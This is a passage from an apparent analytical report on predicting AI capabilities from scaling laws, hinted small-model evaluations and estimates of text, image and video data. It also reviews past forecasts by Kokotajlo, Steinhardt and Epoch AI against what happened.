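The choice of held-out text can even reverse a conclusion. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. They used the same models and test scores throughout, but models trained on RedPajama seemed to reach good scores sooner when they measured loss on web text, and models trained on C4 seemed to when they measured it on source code.

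Details of the test also affect how predictable scores are. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell as scale increased in the data from Gadre and colleagues but followed a clean curve in the data from Magnusson and colleagues. One difference between the two setups was the number of answer options. On BoolQ, the Magnusson models showed no trend, apparently because their losses covered too narrow a range to reveal one.

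Training after pretraining adds another source of error. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that instruction tuning and similar methods can change test scores substantially without changing pretraining compute. A law fitted to pretrained models may therefore mispredict the finished model's scores.

Other recent work is more optimistic. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* predicts accuracy directly from the training budget, without using the loss. With a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, a law with only two coefficients described the results for models with up to 17 billion parameters. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) predicts scores with a neural network instead of a fixed formula, but still calls reliable prediction of this kind an unsolved challenge.

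*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a possible intermediate step, which is to predict the loss on one dataset from the loss on another. This has worked when extrapolating to about 20 times as much computation. A forecaster could use it to estimate the loss on text that resembles the test, which should be more informative than the average loss over all the training data.

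### Giving small models part of the solution

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, November 2026) reports the most encouraging result so far. Small models score near zero on hard tests, which leaves no trend to extrapolate, so the researchers made the same test easier by giving the model hints.

In one version, the prompt includes the beginning of a worked solution. In another, it includes the whole solution with some words hidden. In a third, a stronger model that has seen the solution influences each token of the answer. The team can vary the amount of help, H, from none to a great deal.

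Accuracy rose smoothly with both the amount of help and the size of the model. They fitted both effects together:

score = max(F, B + (A − B) × σ(b₁C + b₂H + b₃))

Here C is the logarithm of training computation or of model size, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. A is the ceiling, B is the lower end of the curve, and F is the score of a model that can't yet do the task. Because the formula adds C and H, extra help has the same effect as extra scale. The team fits the law to small models with many levels of help, then sets H to zero to predict a large model's score without help.

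They tested this on Delphi, a series of language models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ arithmetic operations. Using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations, they predicted the largest model's GSM8K score to within 3 percentage points of the actual 25.9%. The prediction from an ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low.

Across Delphi and four families of released models, hints reduced the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3. For the largest Qwen2.5 model in the study, an ordinary law fitted to two small models predicted a score of almost 100% on a set of competition mathematics problems. The actual score was 12%, and the forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

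Forecasting across a thousandfold increase in computation is a large advance on the fourfold increase that Snell and colleagues managed, but there are several reasons for caution:

- Delphi is the only series in the study that was designed for measuring the effects of scale.
- The forecasts for released models average two kinds of hint. On Delphi, these two had large errors in opposite directions when extrapolating more than tenfold, so part of the accuracy may come from errors cancelling out.
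- The main comparison left out cases in which every model scored zero. It therefore gives little evidence of how often the method would predict an ability that never appears.
- Every test needs a correct worked solution for each problem.

In the same study, van Adrichem and colleagues ranked seven models with very low scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, by their loss on the worked solutions. The correlation with their true ranking was −0.05, which is no better than chance. On the competition mathematics problems, it was 0.33. The models' true scores were very close together, which made them hard to rank, but a developer choosing between similar data mixtures may face the same difficulty.

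### Variation between random seeds

Two training runs with the same design and data can produce different models if their random seeds differ, because the seed sets the network's starting weights and often the order of the data. The seed usually has little effect on the average loss, but it can have a much larger effect on a particular ability, as in the runs on pairs of photographs, where each model either learned the task or stayed at chance.

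When runs divide into successes and failures like this, their average score describes neither group. If one run in five scores 80% and the others score zero, the average is 16%. As models grow, the share of successful runs may rise gradually, so the average can improve smoothly even though each run either succeeds or fails.

Van Adrichem and colleagues found that seeds also affect the forecasts. Their forecasts for Delphi had an average error of 3.3 points when they used several seeds at most levels of computation, compared with 10.2 points when they used only the original seed at each level.

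Training small models with extra seeds takes little computation. Three runs of 10²⁰ operations each use 0.3% as much computation as one run of 10²³. But a developer usually trains the largest model only once, so more small runs can't remove the uncertainty about that run. For an ability that appears with only some seeds, a sensible forecast would give a probability of success as well as an expected score.

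### What several modalities add to the problem

A multimodal model has several losses that a forecaster could use, and they are not on a common scale. Suppose the loss over a whole picture adds up to 1,280. If one tokenizer divides the picture into 256 tokens, the average loss is 5.0 per token. If another divides it into 512 tokens and the total stays the same, the average is 2.5, although the model predicts the picture no better. A threshold for text, such as 2.2, therefore can't be applied to pictures or sound, and someone has to measure a separate threshold for each with a particular tokenizer.

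Apart from the problem of units, much of the loss on an image comes from textures and other details that few tests measure, so the loss can fall without any gain in recognition. Conversely, Henighan and colleagues found that larger image models kept improving at classification after their loss had nearly stopped falling.

Even a model's loss on text about images can be a poor guide to its abilities. When Liew and colleagues introduced images later in training, their models became better at predicting captions but no better at answering questions about pictures. A similar problem can occur in models trained on only one kind of data, if that data isn't prose. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports that loss fell steadily as chemical models and their datasets grew, but in some settings loss alone did not predict how well the models did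 on later tasks.

One could try to predict a test score from all the losses together:

log[y / (1 − y)] = c₀ + c₁ × text loss + c₂ × image loss + c₃ × audio loss

But if every small model trains on the same mixture, the three losses fall together as the models grow, and the forecaster can't tell which one matters. To find out, the forecaster would need models trained on several mixtures. Even then, the formula could miss abilities that depend on how many examples are paired.

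Models with the same text loss can also have different abilities if their training data differ. Snell and colleagues compared two series of open models, OpenLLaMA V1 and V2, which differ only in their training data. They measured every model's loss on the same web text to make the losses comparable. The V2 models began to succeed on MMLU and CommonsenseQA at a higher loss than the V1 models. A forecaster who applied the V1 threshold to V2 would have predicted that both abilities would emerge later than they did.

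Both of those series learned from text alone, and adding images could widen such differences. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, for example, training on images barely changed the average text score but raised scores on spatial problems stated in words.

Finally, models often gain a new modality before good tests for it exist. Wu and colleagues used the training loss to compare their models partly because of a "lack of solid multimodal validation metrics". The team that tested Veo 3 on 62 tasks judged its performance on many of them by watching the videos.

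Each of the methods above needs an agreed test. Most also need other data, such as training examples for fine-tuning, scores from many models for shared factors, and worked solutions for hints. It isn't obvious what partial solution could serve as a hint for a task such as predicting where a thrown ball will land. A developer could give the model the first part of the ball's path, but would have to check that this makes the task easier in the same way as using a larger model does.

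Developers can prepare by writing tests before training starts, including some they expect every current model to fail. They can also save versions of the model during training and, if someone later discovers an ability, test those versions for it. This would show when the ability appeared, which might help predict it in the next model trained on similar data.

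## What forecasters expected from new kinds of data, and what happened

The methods above start from models that are already trained. Other forecasters had much less evidence, so they estimated how much data exists or extrapolated from the general pace of progress. A few of them named the kinds of data that future models would learn from, and some of their predictions can now be checked.

### How much text, image and video data exists

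The most detailed estimates come from the research group Epoch AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) began with text. In their 2024 revision, they estimate that Google's index covers about 250 billion web pages averaging 7,000 bytes of text each, or over 400 trillion tokens at four bytes per token. Their full calculation gives a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

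To compare pictures with text, the forecasters converted pictures into text-equivalent tokens, the amount of text that would hold about as much information. A low estimate is three tokens per picture, while image encoders often use hundreds, so the forecasters took the geometric mean, about 30. At that rate, ten years of photographs at a trillion a year come to 300 trillion tokens.

For video, the forecasters started from YouTube, where people upload 500 hours every minute, or about 10 trillion seconds in ten years. YouTube accounts for 7% of internet traffic, so they assumed it holds 7% of all video, which gives about 135 trillion seconds. Their total of 1,350 trillion tokens implies ten tokens per second of video. Elsewhere in the paper they use 30 tokens per second, which would give about 4,000 trillion tokens.

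Later in 2024, Epoch AI published another set of figures in a report on whether AI training could keep growing until 2030.

| Data | Villalobos and colleagues | Epoch AI, report on 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Text on the indexed web | 510 trillion tokens | 500 trillion tokens |
| Images | 300 trillion (30 tokens each) | 220 trillion (22 tokens each) |
| Video | 1,350 trillion (135 trillion seconds) | 220 trillion (10 trillion seconds) |

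The estimates for video differ by a factor of six, mainly because the two teams drew opposite conclusions from the same fact. In the later report, Epoch AI multiplied YouTube's roughly 14 billion videos by an average length of about ten minutes, and argued that the internet as a whole probably doesn't hold much more video, since YouTube makes up 7% of traffic. Villalobos and colleagues had used that 7% to conclude that the internet holds 14 times as much video as YouTube. Traffic depends on how often people watch videos as well as on how many exist, so it supports neither conclusion well.

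The later report also suggests that images, video and audio could plausibly triple the data available for training. But at 22 tokens per picture or second of video, adding pictures and video to the stock of text would not quite double it, and Epoch AI expects audio to add only 50 trillion to 100 trillion tokens. Tripling the stock with visual data alone would take about 50 tokens per picture or second, which is well within Epoch AI's range of 2 to 290. Epoch AI calls that range "an extremely rough guess".

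Villalobos and colleagues conclude that images and video would not prevent a shortage of data, although they estimate that the two together hold over three times as much data as the indexed web's text. They found that the training sets of notable language models had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year. At that rate, developers would use up the images and video only about 20 months after the text.

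They started from about 10 trillion tokens for the largest training sets of 2024, which implies about 58 trillion in 2026. Inkling's 45 trillion, including images, audio and video, is slightly below that. But Inkling is only one model, and many leading developers keep their totals secret.

Epoch AI's *Will we run out of ML data?* forecast that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026 and images between 2030 and 2060. A 2024 revision moved the forecast for text later, with a median date of 2028 for using up public text. Epoch AI's article *Will we run out of data?* attributes the change to findings that carefully filtered web pages are good training data and that models can learn from the same text more than once. Which video is useful for training, and how often models can reuse it, are still mostly open questions.

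### What a second of video is worth

One side of the dispute over video emphasises how easily people can make more of it. Manufacturers produced about 7 billion camera sensors in 2020. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that if all of them recorded for a year, they would produce about a thousand times the existing stock of video. The supply of text is much harder to expand. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day would add only about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

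The other side points out that video contains little information per byte. A megabyte of plain text is about 250,000 tokens, enough for two novels. At a gigabyte per hour, a megabyte of high-definition video lasts 3.6 seconds, which is equivalent to about 80 tokens by Epoch AI's central estimate. By that measure, text holds roughly 3,000 times as much information per byte.

Computation matters more to a developer than file size, and video takes a lot of that too. Google's documentation in one place gives 263 tokens for a second of video. If a second of video carries as much information as 22 text tokens, the model has to process about 12 video tokens to get the information in one text token. Epoch AI, which gives the figure of 22, expects encoders to become more efficient. It based the figure on an experimental encoder that represents a small picture with only 32 tokens. Each of those tokens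 comes from a vocabulary of 2¹¹ entries, compared with a typical 2¹⁶ for text, so it carries 11/16 as much information as a text token. The picture is therefore worth 32 × 11/16 = 22 text tokens.

The low end of the range, two tokens, is justified differently for pictures and for video. Henighan and colleagues estimated that a picture of 32 by 32 pixels adds about as much information to a description as two or three words. For video, the low end corresponds to a slow rate of speech. Villalobos and colleagues say that nearly everything useful in a video may be in the spoken words, which would limit its value to four or five tokens per second. If so, a developer could transcribe the speech and discard the pictures.

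All these figures also depend on how much of the footage is worth training on. The usable stock is

usable tokens = seconds of video × tokens per second × useful fraction

With 10 trillion seconds of video, the results are as follows.

| Useful fraction | 2 tokens per second | 22 tokens per second | 290 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 trillion | 2.2 trillion | 29 trillion |
| 10% | 2 trillion | 22 trillion | 290 trillion |
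| 100% | 20 trillion | 220 trillion | 2,900 trillion |

Villalobos and colleagues think that 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to use. At 20%, that leaves about 100 trillion tokens. At the central value of 22 tokens per second, video adds 2% to this stock if 1% of the footage is useful, and more than triples it if all of the footage is. The largest estimate in the table is 14,500 times the smallest, and using 135 trillion seconds of video instead of 10 trillion would make every entry 13.5 times as large. The estimates could therefore support calling the supply of video either negligible or nearly unlimited.

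A conversion based on information also assumes that a model can use visual data in place of text, but a single exchange rate can't cover all the uses of that data. Images had a negative value for predicting text in Khandelwal and colleagues' law, while raw video helped slightly in Tong and colleagues' experiment. But video may be far more useful than any amount of text for predicting what a robot's camera will see after a turn.

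More data may also do little to lower text loss. In Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of the basic law, the data term is only about 0.016 at 100 trillion tokens. Tripling the data would lower the loss by about 0.005, even if every video token were as good as a text token. This extrapolates far beyond the models used to fit the law, but it suggests that the better reason to train on video is to teach a model things that text doesn't.

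### A scenario written in 2021

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story of how he expected AI to develop. He was later the lead author of the better-known scenario *AI 2027*. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the 2021 essay with him and called his predictions "frighteningly accurate". His predictions about training data have a more mixed record.

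| Prediction | Year | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind all have GPT-3-sized models trained on "images, video, maybe audio too" | 2022 | The direction was right, but most of these models came in 2023 or later |
| The largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ operations | 2024 | About right |
| Models learn to act as agents by playing games such as Diplomacy | 2025 | Agents arrived, but mainly through training on other tasks |
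| AI assistants can also play video games with their users | 2026 | Assistants arrived, but playing games together did not become a standard feature |

DeepMind came closest to the first prediction with Flamingo, a 2022 model trained on text and visual data. Google followed in 2023 with Gemini, which took text, audio and visual input. Meta, formerly Facebook, had Chameleon in 2024, a 34-billion-parameter model of text and images, but it was only about a fifth the size of GPT-3. Some of these companies may have had larger multimodal models before they announced them.

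Kokotajlo also expected the new data to make a large difference. He wrote that the models of 2022 would make GPT-3 look primitive "thanks to the multimodal pre-training and the fine-tuning". ChatGPT, the model that impressed the public that year, could handle only text at its release. Fine-tuning contributed a lot to its success, so that half of his explanation holds up well.

His figure for the largest training run matches the estimate Villalobos and colleagues cite for the biggest models of the time. Forecasters could extrapolate from a long record of growth in computation, but nobody had yet trained a model of GPT-3's size on video.

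He was also wrong about where the training data for agents would come from. He had expected developers to combine language models with the game-playing systems of the 2010s. Instead, he told Collier, they built training environments from problems in mathematics, coding and web research, which depend mostly on text and code, the earliest steps in the sequence.

Kokotajlo says video-game companions are missing because most games are visual and many run in real time, so a model would have to process a huge number of visual tokens for little extra revenue. He says he should have done more rough arithmetic on the business side. A forecast may therefore be right that a model could learn from some kind of data and still fail because processing that data costs too much.

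This scoring is generous, since Kokotajlo was judging his own work and some predictions in such a detailed story will come true by chance. He also says he was lucky to get some of the exact years right. Still, he published the essay in advance and in enough detail for others to check.

### A contest with a video test

Also in August 2021, a research group led by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, launched a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Participants predicted what the best published score on each of four tests would be on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. They gave a probability distribution as well as a single number, so a reviewer could check whether they had been overconfident.

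One of the four tests was Something-Something v2, a collection of short clips of hand movements on which Assran and colleagues later tested V-JEPA 2. Two others, MATH and MMLU, used text. The fourth measured how well a model recognised small photographs altered to mislead it. These were the results for the first year.

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
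| MMLU, general knowledge | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something-Something v2, video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered photographs | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecast for video was the closest of the four. Both results on text fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, and the MATH score was about four times as high as predicted. A language model called Minerva achieved that score on the day the forecasts came due. The best MATH score when the forecasts were made was 6.9%, so forecasters had very little progress to extrapolate from.

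This result doesn't show that video abilities are easy to forecast. The test asks a model to choose from a fixed list of actions, and scores were already high, which left less room for surprise. It also measures how well a model recognizes what happens in video, however it learned to, so a good forecast doesn't show what training on video adds to other abilities. The best version of V-JEPA 2 scored 77.3% on the same clips in 2025, only two points above the best score of 2022. V-JEPA 2 may not have held the record, but scores did not leap as they had on MATH.

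The forecasters had weak incentives, since the prize money for each test averaged only about $80 per participant over all four years. But better-paid forecasters also underestimated scores on MATH. A group with a strong record, commissioned separately to predict the 2026 score, gave only about a one-in-four chance that it would exceed the level Minerva reached in 2022.

Steinhardt's review after the second year, *AI forecasting two years in*, covers his own forecasts for MATH and MMLU along with those of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. This time he found that the experts did fairly well. They had already seen the first jump, and may have come to expect faster progress on such tests as a result.

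### Predictions about unusual data

Steinhardt made a broader forecast in his 2023 essay *What will GPT 2030 look like?* He expected the large models of 2030 to learn from "molecular structures, network traffic, low-level machine code, astronomical images, and brain scans", as well as text and ordinary images. Such a model might understand stars and genes much better than people while still struggling with basic physical tasks.

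His first reason was commercial. A chemist or an engineer would find it useful to discuss a protein or a design with a model that could both explain and edit it. His second was that text was running out, while some scientific sources were enormous. He expected astronomy to produce exabytes of data a day (an exabyte is a million terabytes) and put genomics at about a tenth of an exabyte.

The estimated supply again depends on how much of the data is new. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that astronomy and genomics could, at face value, provide about a thousand times as many tokens as text, images and video, but they warn that the data are extremely repetitive and noisy. Epoch AI notes that at most 0.4% of the human genome varies between individuals. It estimates that all biological sequences, with duplicates removed, come to tens of trillions of tokens, much less than the stock of text.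 The commercial reason for using such data seems stronger, because a small set of protein data could be valuable to a drug company even if it did little to relieve a shortage of text.

Steinhardt's prediction isn't due until 2030. Specialised models already learn from chemical structures, and Aghajanyan and colleagues included molecules in their training mixtures in 2023. Inkling is a general-purpose model, and its developers list only text, images, audio and video as training data. Their description is too brief to rule out small amounts of other data, such as scientific images, so it is only weak evidence against Steinhardt's view.

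Elsewhere in the essay, Steinhardt extrapolates from measured rates of improvement, which he recommends over guessing what "feels reasonable". He had little to extrapolate from here, because no one had measured how fast general-purpose models improve when they train on brain scans or network traffic. He argued instead from what companies would want and what data existed. That is a reasonable way to predict which data developers will try, but it gives little basis for predicting what a model will learn.

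### The record for AI as a whole

Most forecasters have underestimated overall AI progress. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did so by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September.

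Even forecasts for a few months ahead have quickly become outdated. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reviews predictions made in mid-January on subjects including games, logistics and video. By early March, the forecast for the length of software tasks AI could complete already looked clearly too conservative.

Combining many tests into one score removes some of the irregularity of individual tests. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, on which the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, which was ahead of the trend and five points above the previous record. Five points is about four months of progress at the earlier rate. The trend was a useful guide to the general level of ability, but it underestimated this result.

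None of these records separates progress by kind of data. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* discusses a survey designed partly to track whether AI is starting to automate AI research, which depends on more than training data. A model's index score can rise because it learned from more video, reasons for longer or is larger, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

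### Whether new kinds of data deserve the credit

Models improved rapidly during the years when developers added images, audio and video, but much else changed too. According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate, with wide uncertainty, that better methods cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Together, these changes were equivalent to increasing computation about tenfold a year. Developers also began training models extensively on problems with checkable answers.

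Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls computation "the key to AI progress", though it describes algorithms and data as important too. Ranking computation first is plausible, but its effects are hard to separate from those of data, because a larger budget lets a developer use more computation and train on more data of every kind.

The shortage of text, one of the main reasons for expecting visual data to matter, can't explain much of the growth so far. If the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens, even Inkling's whole training set is only about 9% as large. Developers may have run short of the best text in particular subjects, but most of them probably did not yet need video to keep their training sets growing.

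The controlled experiments described earlier also suggest that visual data has a limited effect on text performance. Adding images barely changed the average text scores of Wu and colleagues' models but greatly improved some visual scores. Improvements in reading text in pictures or recognising movement can therefore reasonably count as gains from visual data. No similar evidence shows that images or video caused the large gains in mathematics and programming, and the jump on MATH in 2022 came from a language model. But the controlled experiments used small models, so they can't rule out a larger effect at the scale of current systems.

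Code is different because developers added it before most of this growth and because it is directly useful for programming. The agents that Kokotajlo described learned partly by practicing on coding problems, which would have been far less useful to a model that had never seen code. It is unknown how much of their success comes from code in pretraining and how much from later practice.

Sometimes there is no single correct way to divide the credit, even with complete information. Suppose an assistant has to read a screen correctly and then choose the right action, and at first it does each half the time. If the two are independent, it succeeds at 25% of tasks. Training on images raises its accuracy at reading the screen to 90%, and training on reasoning raises its accuracy at choosing the action to 90%, so its success rate rises to 81%.

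If the developer adds the image training first, it appears to contribute 20 percentage points, raising success from 25% to 45%. If the developer adds it after the reasoning training, it appears to contribute 36 points, raising success from 45% to 81%. To measure this difference, the developer would have to train four versions of the model: one with neither kind of training, one with only image training, one with only reasoning training, and one with both. A developer can afford this for a small model, but at the largest scale it would mean paying for several very expensive models that the developer didn't intend to release.
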